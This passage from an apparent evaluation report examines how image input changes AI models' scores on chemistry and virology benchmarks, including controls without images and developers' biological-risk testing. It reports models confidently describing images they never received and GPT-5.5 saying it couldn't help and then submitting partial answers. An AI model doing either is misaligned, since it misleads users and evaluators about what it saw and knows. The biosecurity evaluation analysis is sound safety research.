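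On 100 of the organic synthesis questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduates' average. The models' average score roughly halved when the researchers swapped in images from other situations, which shows that the pictures mattered. Ten people make a small comparison group, but the best model came within about two points of the PhD-level average, and newer models already exist.

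These results weaken the conclusion Alampara and colleagues drew in 2024, that models couldn't make up for a user's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench. The models they tested recognised laboratory equipment 77% of the time but got only 46% on questions about laboratory situations, such as which of two set-ups was more dangerous. Their conclusion was reasonable for those models, but it is harder to defend now that models make some practical judgements almost as well as people with PhDs.

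However, a model that scores higher than an undergraduate may still not help one, partly because the beginner has to supply a useful picture. Experts chose the images in LabOPBench, VIALS and MicroVQA, and in LabOPBench they also wrote the account of the experiment and made sure that the evidence was sufficient to answer the question. A beginner may photograph the wrong thing, or leave out the earlier step that would explain what the photograph shows. Many faults are also invisible, such as the wrong concentration in a clear liquid.

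A good assistant would ask for another photograph or the missing background, but current models may not do so reliably. Asadi and colleagues asked models questions about images without providing the images. On average, the models described the missing images in confident detail more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. A blurred photograph differs from a missing one because it may at least prompt the model to say that it can't see clearly. But if an upload fails, the model could still give the user a detailed diagnosis of a dish it hasn't seen.

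The beginner also has to judge whether the answer is right. Lau and colleagues asked models to rate their own confidence, and even high-confidence answers were correct at most 30% of the time. An expert can check a doubtful reading against the image, but the beginner in the yeast example asked for help because they couldn't interpret the image. Even after a correct diagnosis, the person still has to carry out the remedy, which may take manual skill that can't be learned from a description. Only laboratory trials with beginners can show how much this limits them.

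These objections reduce the likely benefit to beginners most when the picture requires a microscope they can't operate, which is also where the models are weakest at reading images. They matter least when an ordinary phone photograph shows the fault clearly and the remedy is simple, such as throwing away the contaminated dish and starting again.

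## Comparing the same model with the image, without it, and with a written description

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, because the wording may give the answer away or the question may have been in the model's training data. A score on image questions can therefore include answers the model would have got right anyway. To measure how much the image itself contributes, testers run the same model on the same questions with the image, without it, and with a written description in its place.

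### Scores without any picture

Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six tests of image and video understanding, but withheld the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had reached with the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across tests and was highest on the medical tests.

On MicroVQA, the microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions correctly without the images (32%), and GPT-5.1 answered 456 (44%). With the images, they scored 68.8% and 61.5%. The images therefore raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 37 points and GPT-5.1's by about 18, although their scores with images were only 7 points apart. Part of the difference in gains may come from Gemini 3 Pro declining to answer more often when it had no image.

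In a more extreme demonstration, the researchers trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading vision model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how people and software wrote the questions.

### Taking the picture away

An image-removed control deletes the picture and keeps the rest of the question. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used one to check 1,180 multiple-choice questions drawn from 383 chemistry papers. Each question shows a molecule or a reaction and names an effect that chemists observed. All four answer choices explain the effect, but each attributes it to a different feature of the drawing, so the wording alone should reveal little about which answer is correct.

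On 600 of these questions, removing the image lowered GPT-5's score from 77.0% to 23.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.0% to 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 78.5% to 24.5%. Guessing would get 25% right on a single try. But Chen and colleagues asked each question three times, and their main results count it as correct only if at least two answers were right. Independent random guesses would score about 16% under that rule. Without the image, the models therefore did roughly as well as guessing, so nearly all of their success depended on the drawing.

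Removing the images can affect weak and strong models very differently. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, removed the images from US chemistry olympiad questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 87.7% with the images, lost 35.8 points on the local exams and 41.3 on the national ones. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.4 points on the local exams. A developer that tested only the small model might have concluded that the images were irrelevant, when in fact the model couldn't use them.

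Instructions also affect the result. GPT-4.1-mini scored 9.3 points lower on the local exams without the images, but in those runs it wasn't told to reason step by step. When Cui and colleagues added that instruction, its score with the images rose from 48.3% to 74.6%, so the 9.3-point difference may understate how much the images can add.

Testers also have to decide what to tell the model about the missing picture. Asadi and colleagues compared two versions of the control on GPT-5.1, one that asked the question as if the picture were there and one that said it was missing and told the model to guess. The model scored lower on all three tests when told to guess, which makes the gain from the image look larger. This error is conservative when a developer argues that vision adds little, because it works against that claim, but it favors a test's author who wants to show that the questions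 require vision.

Even a well-run image-removed control measures how much the model needs the information in the picture, but not how much it needs that information as an image. The pictures in ChemExplain are structure drawings, and a chemist can write many of those as a line of SMILES. The 54-point fall describes a user who has a drawing but no way to convey it to the model, and few real users are in that situation.

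Even when a model scores much lower without the image, better image perception may not help much. GPT-5.4, the best model on the full test, got 140 of the 600 questions wrong. A chemist who examined its reasoning attributed only 10 of those mistakes to misreading the structure. In 100 cases, the model had identified the relevant features and had the necessary chemical knowledge, but chose the wrong feature as the main cause. Perfect perception would have raised its score by less than 2 percentage points if the other mistakes had stayed the same.

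### Five versions of each question

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *DISSECT*, tried to find out where a model fails by giving it each question in five forms. The test has 7,000 chemistry and 5,000 biology questions from Indian school textbooks and exams for grades 9 to 12. The paper gives the number of models as 18, although its main table lists 17. These are three of the sets of scores, in per cent:

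| What the model receives | GPT-5, chemistry | GPT-5, biology | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 71.2 | 78.3 | 63.8 |
| Question only | 24.3 | 51.2 | 21.6 |
| Image with the question printed on it | 62.4 | 71.1 | 54.7 |
| Image with labels added by people, and question | 79.1 | 84.2 | 75.3 |
| The model's own description, and question | 72.0 | 78.9 | 69.4 |

For the last row, the model first sees the image and the question and writes a description without answering. It then answers from the description alone. Kukreja and colleagues calculate five measures from these scores:

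- **Language prior gap** = question only ÷ image and question
- **Extraction gap** = image and question − image with the question printed on it
- **Perception gap** = labelled image − image and question
- **Integration gap** = own description − image and question
- **Perception fidelity** = labelled image − own description

For GPT-5 in chemistry, the language prior gap is the ratio of 24.3 to 71.2, or 0.34. The model loses 8.8 points when it has to read the question from the picture (the extraction gap) and gains 7.9 points when people label what the image shows (the perception gap). The integration gap is 0.8 points and perception fidelity is 7.1.

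Given only the question, the models averaged 37% of the full score in chemistry and 68% in biology. The biology figure is high even though the researchers had checked the questions by hand and removed those that a person could solve from the text. The models evidently answered many of the remaining questions from memory or from hints in the wording. Asadi and colleagues' results also suggest that manual checks miss questions that models can answer this way.

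The ratio is a poor guide to uplift because a model that gains little from the image can still have a high ratio. The smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, scored only 14.2% in chemistry without the image, but its ratio of 0.50 was higher than GPT-5's. The difference between the scores is more useful. GPT-5 gained 46.9 points from the image in chemistry and 27.1 in biology, while the small model gained 14.2 in chemistry.

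### Models that do better from their own descriptions

The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did better answering from their own descriptions of the image than from the image itself. According to the paper, the average advantage was 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology, though the models in its table average 8.1 and 6.0, perhaps because one model is missing. For the three closed models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the advantage was never more than 0.8 points.

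Writing a description may help because it gives the model more time to think, and Kukreja and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions. InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, scored 62.4% when answering directly from the image and 64.7% when told to reason step by step. When it wrote a description first, it scored 63.6% using both the description and the image, and 68.9% using the description alone. Extra thinking therefore explains only part of the advantage, and having the image available while answering seems to have lowered the score. GPT-5 instead did better with step-by-step reasoning (74.6%) than with its own description (72.0%).

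This matters for developers of open-weight models because users can easily do the same by asking for a description and pasting it into a new conversation. A test that only presents the image and the question together could underestimate by 6 to 10 points what those users can get from the model.

By contrast, if a closed model such as GPT-5 does as well with its own written description as with the image, words can convey nearly everything it can see. A text-only model of similar ability should then lose little if an equally good vision model describes the image for it. But GPT-5 was given the question before it wrote the description, so the description could focus on relevant details, and diagrams in school textbooks are drawn to be clear. A photograph of a culture dish may be harder to describe as completely.

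### Replacing the picture with someone else's words

In a description control, the model receives someone else's written description instead of the image, which is closer to what a person with a text-only model would do.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, ran all three conditions on questions from international science olympiads. They chose 12 questions that depend on an image, four each in physics, chemistry and biology, and gave them to 12 vision-capable models. Each model answered every question four times with the image, four times with an accurate written description and four times with neither. These are the average scores for chemistry and biology, in per cent:

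| Condition | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 53.72 | 85.79 |
| Written description | 48.70 | 84.99 |
| Neither | 17.73 | 76.50 |

In chemistry, adding the image raised the score from 17.73 to 53.72, a gain of about 36 points. A written description alone raised it to 48.70, a gain of about 31 points, or 86% of the gain from the image. The image therefore added about 5 points over the description. Using the same models and questions, a developer that reported only the gain over no image would make vision look seven times as valuable as one that reported only the gain over a description.

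In biology, the image raises the score by about 9 points over no visual information and by 0.8 points over a written description. Without either, the model scores 76.50%, and much of that may come from guessing, since the olympiad's biology questions include true-or-false statements and other fixed choices.

The 95% interval for the image's gain over a written description runs from 0.6 to 9.6 points in chemistry and from −2.1 to 3.7 in biology. With only four questions in each subject, one unusual figure could change either result. The chemistry result is at least plausible, because a molecule's arrangement in space is easy to get wrong in writing.

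These comparisons use one model throughout, so they don't directly show how a new model compares with an older text-only one. They come close when the new model is a frozen language model with an image adapter added. The old and new models then process plain text identically and should score the same from a written description, so the new model's whole advantage is how much better it scores with the image than with the description. If the language weights have changed, the developer also has to run the old model on the descriptions and add any difference between the two models' description scores to that gain.

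### When the description beats the picture

The comparison can also come out against the image. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, tested models on difficult chemistry problems with several linked parts and awarded partial credit for each step. Every figure has a written description of what a competent reader would take from it, and all the models received the same descriptions. Seven models did the test both ways. These are their scores when they had to solve the whole problem at once:

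| Model | With images | With descriptions | Advantage of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 | +1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 | −6.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 | −6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 | −7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 | −7.7 |

Four of the seven models scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the images. This gap is close to the 7.9 points GPT-5 gained in chemistry in DISSECT when people labelled the image for it. In both cases, models scored higher when a person had already done some of the reading.

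A general difficulty with this control is that whoever writes the description may already have done some of the interpretation being tested. Alampara and colleagues found that models did nearly 35% better at identifying peak positions in X-ray diffraction patterns when they received the positions as text. But a list of positions is already the result of reading the graph. The comparison is fair if the user's instrument exports such a list, but misleading if the user has only a printout.

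The results in ChemArgus also depend on how the models work through a problem. When Claude Opus 5 received the correct result of each part before starting the next, it scored 64.9% with images and 61.7% with descriptions, whereas without those results it scored higher with descriptions. A developer who wants to measure the most a user could achieve should run both versions and take the higher score, since a user of a vision model can type a description as well as upload an image.

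The differences are also less certain than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models on the list, graded all the open-ended answers. It gave itself the lowest score with images, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Guo and colleagues say human spot checks agreed well with its grades, but give no figure. They report a single score for each condition, without repeated runs, error bars or the number of problems. The three small advantages for images could easily be chance. The four larger differences are more convincing because they are so similar, though all four could be skewed if the grader grades answers based on descriptions more leniently.

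### The GLM-5.2 result

A user who can't describe a picture well can have another program do it. To test this, Guo and colleagues paired each of nine models with Qwen3-VL, which converted the image into text whenever the model chose to call it. Five models had lower whole-problem scores with Qwen3-VL than with the curated descriptions, including Claude Opus 5, which dropped 15.4 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which dropped 12.7. GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 each scored about a point higher with Qwen3-VL, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 11.7 points higher.

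It raised GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, from 23.5% to 52.0%. That put GLM-5.2 ahead of every other model with the reader, including Claude Opus 5 at 46.2%.

Extra visual information is unlikely to explain a rise of 28.5 points. The curated descriptions were good enough for Claude Opus 5 to score 61.5% from them, and the same reader made most of the other models do worse. If the reader had been extracting important details missing from the descriptions, more of those models should have improved.

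More likely, something other than the picture changed. Qwen3-VL is itself a language model, so it may have returned partial solutions as well as descriptions. Calling Qwen3-VL may also have led GLM-5.2 to work in more steps, or to finish answers that it had previously cut short. Or the text-only score may be too low. In ScienceArena, the earlier GLM-5.1 worked from written descriptions of the figures and scored 48.5 out of 60 on the 2026 chemistry olympiad, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7 scored with the original images. It would be odd if GLM-5.2 were so much worse at using descriptions.

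Repeating the runs would show whether the result is stable. Guo and colleagues could also keep the reader's interface but have it return the curated description whenever the model calls it. If GLM-5.2 still scored around 50%, the improvement would have come from the way the model worked rather than from any information the reader extracted.

Whether Claude's vision appears to add much to freely available tools depends on the baseline. Claude Opus 5 with images scores 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 with descriptions, but less than 2 points higher than GLM-5.2 with the reader.

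Other evidence also shows that text-only models can compete with models that see the images when someone has checked the descriptions they're given. On four physics and chemistry olympiads from 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave text-only models descriptions drafted by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with corrections where a review found errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 87.8% this way. Among the models given images, GPT-5.5 did best with an average of 93.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 79.9%. The models differ in much more than vision, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

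Software that reads chemical structures is less dependable on difficult drawings. Chen and colleagues used specialised software to convert the structures in 100 chemistry papers into SMILES, but after quality checks they lost 68.5% of the structures, most often those with large rings or unusual drawing styles. *ChemVTS-Bench* (2025) tests how well models reason from a correct string by giving them SMILES in place of the picture, but a user with a complicated drawing must first obtain that string.

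### Choosing the comparison

Each control supports a different statement about uplift:

| Image input compared with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| No image | Whether the answers depend on what the picture contains |
| A specialist's description | What vision adds for an expert or a well-staffed team |
| A beginner's description | What vision adds for a novice |
| An external reader and a text-only model | What the new model adds to tools people already have |
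| The model's own description | Whether the ordinary test understates what users can get |
| An image that people have labelled | How much better perception could add in a later model |

The comparisons are most informative together, especially when the image seems to make no difference. Suppose a model scores 40% both with and without the image. If a good description raises the score to 60%, the image contains useful information that the model can't extract, but a successor with better vision might. If the score stays at 40% with the description, the question may not need the image, or the model may lack the knowledge to use it. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from the first two conditions alone, and the cases differ in how long a finding of no effect will hold.

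### Who writes the description

An experiment by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, shows how far the describer can change the result. They had GPT-4o write two descriptions for each of 1,000 questions about everyday photographs. One contained what a model needed to answer correctly, and the other was wrong in a way that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4o then answered the questions under several conditions:

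| What GPT-4o received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accurate description, no image | 90.1% |
| Image alone | 78.4% |
| Image and wrong description | 70.8% |
| Wrong description, no image | 17.6% |

With the image, the model scored 12 points lower than with the accurate description and 61 points higher than with the wrong one. Both comparisons used the same model, photographs and questions.

These descriptions are extremes, because GPT-4o had the right answer when it wrote the accurate ones and wrote the wrong ones to mislead. A beginner's description would usually fall between them, and would more often be incomplete than false. The descriptions in ScienceArena and ChemArgus are near the accurate end, because people with expertise wrote or checked them. The small or negative gains from using the image instead of a description in those studies are therefore reasonable estimates for an expert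 who can write equally good descriptions. They are probably too low for beginners, but none of these studies used descriptions written by beginners.

A beginner who uploads a photograph with a confident but wrong explanation may also get less help than one who uploads it without comment. Deng and colleagues told the models that the text might be wrong, but many relied on it anyway. On questions about documents, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.5% when a wrong description accompanied the image, and GPT-4o's fell from 85.0% to 73.6%. Claude Sonnet's fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%. These models are old, and the best current ones may be harder to mislead.

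A developer could measure the novice's case directly by asking people with a basic science background to describe each test image for someone who can't see it, then giving their descriptions to the text-only model. The describers should know what problem they are trying to solve, as a real user would, but not the answer. The model should also be able to ask them questions, because a beginner who doesn't think to mention a second kind of colony can often answer when asked whether all the colonies look alike. A control that allows only one description and no questions will overstate what vision adds, even when real beginners write the descriptions.

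## How developers test models that can see for biological and chemical capability

Researchers can measure how much an image adds to what a model could have answered without it, but developers rarely publish safety test results this way. They usually report one score per test, even when only some of the questions have pictures.

### The first tests with scientific images

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published when the company added image input to GPT-4, warned that combining text and vision could produce abilities that neither has alone. OpenAI asked outside experts to try the model on scientific images. They found it could interpret complex figures from specialised publications but sometimes merged two neighbouring labels into a term that doesn't exist, missed mathematical symbols, and misread positions and colours. It also misidentified some illegal drugs from drawings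 of their structures. OpenAI concluded that the model was too unreliable for high-risk tasks such as identifying dangerous compounds.

These trials produced examples of what the model could and couldn't do, but no score to compare with the text-only GPT-4's. The weakness they revealed was only temporary reassurance, because better vision could remove it.

In 2024, OpenAI still tested GPT-4o for biological risk using only text, although it had trained the model on images too. Experts and novices answered questions about biological threats with and without the model, and the model answered a separate set of questions about tacit knowledge. OpenAI rated the biological risk as low. That rating may have been right, but the tests included no images, so they couldn't measure what the model's vision contributed.

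Experts still test image understanding informally. In April 2026, three scientists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They showed the later version two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both figures correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 did. Because the study was unpublished, the model probably hadn't memorised an explanation of the figures. But two figures are too few to show how often it would interpret such figures correctly.

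### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is a repeatable test that includes images. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed or what to do next. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the three benchmarks that developers use most often for biological risk.

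SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test built from more than 500 questions that 68 virologists contributed from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out both general laboratory methods and material it considered too hazardous. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 have an image and 101 are text only.

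In the version that developers use, each question describes a situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The model must select every true statement and no false ones, and it gets no partial credit. Random guessing therefore scores very low, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024.

This rule can greatly magnify the effect of an image. Suppose a question has six statements, and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get 0.9⁶, or 53%, of such questions right. If one statement depends on the picture and the model has to guess because the picture is missing, its score falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.5, or 30%. The rule can also hide better vision, because a model that reads the picture perfectly gets no credit if it misjudges an unrelated statement.

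The same arithmetic helps to explain why human experts score so low. Thirty-six virologists took parts of the test that matched their specialities and averaged 22.1%. With six statements per question, a person could get that score by judging 78% of the statements correctly, and a model that scores 56% would need to judge about 91% correctly. The model is still clearly better, but the gap is smaller when measured per statement than per question.

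Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that models may outscore individual specialists because they have learned from the writings of many. The answer key reflects the agreement of several virologists, and individual specialists were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, so some answers marked wrong may be correct. A high score therefore shows that a model gives the advice a group of experts would give, but not that the advice works in the lab.

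The test also does not show that a beginner could get the same advice, because experts supplied both the details and the pictures. SecureBio responds that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where such a question arises. This argument is more plausible for the written details than for the pictures.

### Scores and thresholds

The table shows how scores have risen. Anthropic's figures come from its system cards for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. SecureBio's more recent figures come from its own pre-release tests, including those in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

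| Model | VCT score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
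| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (updated set-up) | 58% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

SecureBio also tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.8% on VCT and 57.7% on a second version, VCT-v2. These were the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on either test. In its summary of the results, OpenAI doesn't explain how the two versions differ.

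The companies compare these scores with different human baselines. Anthropic considers a result notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile expert score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was above both in October 2024, so developers learn little when a new model passes either one. To find out whether vision has made a difference, they have to look at how much the score changed.

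VCT may nevertheless become more important to OpenAI's decisions. It is one of four tests the company uses to judge whether a model has reached its High threshold. OpenAI says two of the others may have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and it is considering retiring them. That would leave VCT and ProtocolQA, a set of 108 written questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Astra is above the threshold on VCT and below it on ProtocolQA, so VCT, which uses images, would be the only remaining test to support a High rating for Astra.

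### The limits of comparing published scores

Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only biological risk evaluations that people can easily compare across companies and over time. This holds for large differences, such as the one between o3 and Opus 5, but smaller differences can come from how a company runs the test.

Changes to test software can affect scores. When Anthropic updated its VCT software to support the reasoning settings of newer models, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which put Mythos 5 ahead. The questions remained comparable, and Anthropic doesn't think these changes in score reflect meaningful differences in capability.

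Developers also choose which version of a model to report. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in development and published the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the most the model can do, but the best of several scores tends to be higher than the score from a single snapshot, even if all the snapshots are equally capable.

If a developer tested its old text model and its new vision model with different set-ups, it could find a score change of three or four points that had nothing to do with images. Errors of this size matter because, in an earlier experiment with chemistry olympiad questions, scores were only about five points higher with images than with written descriptions. Developers need to test both models with the same settings, number of attempts and rule for choosing a snapshot.

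SecureBio publishes a dashboard of its results, including VCT scores, for models from nine companies. It runs every model through a standard process with identical configurations, so the dashboard is a better source for comparing small differences between models than scores copied from different companies' reports. Identical settings alone don't show how much of a score comes from vision and how much from knowledge.

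### TroubleshootingBench and the experimenter's eyes

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench covers similar practical knowledge in text. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially so that a model couldn't answer by recalling the published version. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each of which introduced a realistic mistake and described the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake in a short answer.

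Twelve other PhD-level experts provided the human baseline, and OpenAI set the threshold at their estimated 80th percentile, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%.

Astra's lead over the expert threshold was 12 points on TroubleshootingBench and about 25 points on VCT. The tests differ in the procedures covered, the experts used for comparison and the form of the answers, so the difference between the two leads shouldn't be attributed to vision. Recognising a correct statement in a list is also easier in some ways than writing an answer from scratch.

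TroubleshootingBench is more useful for showing what a model can do after someone has observed the result. The scientist who wrote each question knew what had gone wrong and chose the words to describe the failure. In that respect, every question resembles the description controls in academic studies, with a specialist making the observations. In VCT's image questions, the model has to do some of the observing itself.

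Adding vision could therefore help people who can't describe a failed experiment, yet leave the TroubleshootingBench score unchanged. A developer that used only this test would miss the improvement.

SecureBio modelled two of its text-only tests on VCT, which allows a somewhat closer comparison. One covers common methods in molecular biology, and the other covers work with human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, 56.2% on the molecular biology test and 64.7% on the human pathogen test. It may have scored lower on VCT because the images are hard to read or because the questions about viruses are harder.

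The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is more suggestive of an effect from better vision. In SecureBio's tests, the VCT score rose from about 54% to 57.8%, while the score on the human pathogen test slipped from 66.5% to 65.9% and the score on World-Class Bio, a written test of rare specialist knowledge, fell from 67.6% to 61.6%. VCT, the only one of the three that includes images, was also the only one on which the score improved. One would expect this pattern if Astra saw better than Sol but knew no more biology, but chance or a change in testing conditions could also produce a four-point rise. Better vision could not be the explanation if the same rise appeared in VCT's 101 text-only questions.

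### Refusals and helpful-only models

Refusals affect all these scores. Testers commonly count them as wrong, leave out the refused questions, or count them as correct to get a cautious upper limit.

OpenAI publishes the first and third figures for GPT-6 Astra. The middle column can be calculated from them, assuming the model got no credit for questions it refused.

| Test | Images? | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct | Threshold |
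|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | On some questions | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | No | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | No | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | No | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are scored affects whether Astra passes the tacit knowledge threshold, but not whether it passes the other three. Astra does better on VCT than on TroubleshootingBench if refusals count as wrong, and very slightly worse if they count as correct.

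How a developer treats refusals changes the VCT score by about seven points. Treating them differently with and without the image could therefore hide a real effect of vision or create a false one.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a refusal. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 complex biological tasks to carry out with software, the model sometimes said that it couldn't help and then submitted a partly correct answer. Excluding every answer that contains a refusal would discard evidence of what the model can do, but counting only the final score would miss knowledge that the model withheld. SecureBio observed no refusals from GPT-5.5 on VCT.

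A helpful-only model, which SecureBio calls "railfree", avoids much of this difficulty. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for VCT. OpenAI published VCT results for the standard version of Astra and adjusted for refusals afterwards. For its 57.8% score, SecureBio also used a standard pre-release version with the production classifiers switched off, and it excluded refusals.

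Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still considered refusing, or did worse than expected, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes). Anthropic also suspects that some scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 than in the finished model. A helpful-only model may differ from the finished one in more than its refusals, because it was trained differently.

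OpenAI's results don't show a consistent penalty. OpenAI compared the standard and helpful-only versions of Astra on three tests of biological prediction, and the helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the other. A study of images needs to use the same helpful-only version throughout. Any weakness caused by its training would then affect the scores both with and without the image, and much of the effect should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

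### The missing scores without images

OpenAI and Anthropic publish VCT scores for Astra, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in their system cards, but no scores with the images removed. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 doesn't include that control either. So readers can't tell how many of the picture questions these models would answer correctly from the wording alone.

The composition of the test allows a rough limit. Because 221 of the 322 questions have images, the total is a weighted average:

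**VCT score = 0.686 × score on image questions + 0.314 × score on text questions**

Astra scored 55.8%. Answering all 101 text-only questions correctly would have given it 31.4%, so it must have answered at least 36% of the image questions correctly. But it may have answered some of those without using the image, as other leading models did on the microscopy questions discussed earlier.

SecureBio's web-search check makes VCT harder to solve without expertise, but a model with a specialist's knowledge might still infer the likely problem from the written account of the experiment.

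Some testers publish results for the text-only questions separately. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* used this subset to test 27 models from several companies, and the best score rose more than fourfold over the three years it covers. OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as virologists on both the subset and the full test, where it scored 43.8% against their 22.1%. These ratios don't suggest that o3's lead came from its ability to see, though they are too rough to establish whether it did.

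SecureBio likewise charted GPT-5.5's results on the text-only subset alongside those on the full test. Evaluators can use the subset to compare a vision-language model with one that can't accept images, such as gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Both models can answer the same 101 questions under the same conditions, so the difference in their scores directly measures the change in text ability.

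The image subset can't measure how much a model gains from seeing the images, because its questions differ from the text questions. A model that scored 60% on the text questions and 54% on the image questions might have scored only 20% on the image questions without the images. The difference between the 60% and the 54% would reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the model's vision.

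To find the gain, a tester would have to run the 221 image questions again with the pictures deleted. This should take little work, since the questions and automatic scoring already exist. A description control would take more, because somebody would have to write the descriptions. SecureBio could keep the questions private and still release three scores for each model, one with pictures, one without, and one with descriptions.

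### The gap in chemistry

Anthropic's list of evaluations for Mythos 5, from June 2026, includes VCT for virology but no image-based test for chemistry. Anthropic assessed chemical risk through expert trials of the model (red-teaming) and a study in which chemists worked with or without it. In its description, Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the chemists showed the model an image.

The red-teamers found that Mythos 5 sometimes couldn't generate or check correct molecular notation, including SMILES strings. If a model handles notation badly, a user may get better results by giving it a drawing of the molecule, even when an exact written equivalent exists. Testing this requires giving the model the same molecules in both forms.

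The results of expert trials also depend heavily on which experts take part. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Averaging ratings this far apart wouldn't reveal a modest gain from vision. Comparing the same chemists' work with and without images would help, but a panel this small could still miss the gain.

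Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming of Opus 5 for chemical weapons because it judged that the model didn't exceed the capabilities of Mythos 5. It kept its monitoring and classifiers for chemical risks. Skipping the red-teaming can be reasonable when testing time is limited and Mythos 5 has already been thoroughly assessed, but any gap in that assessment carries over to Opus 5.

OpenAI's four tests for its High threshold are all about biology, as are SecureBio's tests of Astra. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports an automated chemistry test with images for these models. The evidence that vision helps with chemistry comes from academic benchmarks built on exams and published papers. These benchmarks show that models can use drawings of molecules, but they don't cover the practical problems that would matter most to someone trying to make a weapon.

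Experts could build a chemical counterpart to VCT without using hazardous material. They could write questions about failures in ordinary chemistry and include photographs, spectra and other results from their own laboratories.

### Safeguards when the request contains an image

Images complicate the testing of safeguards because the harmful meaning of a request may be clear only from the words and the picture together.

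OpenAI tests image input with forbidden requests that combine text and images, and reports the results by category of harm. But its discussion of Astra's results doesn't mention biology or compare the image requests with text versions. Without that comparison, a better score on the image tests could reflect a general improvement in safety training, and Astra could still be less cautious with images than with text.

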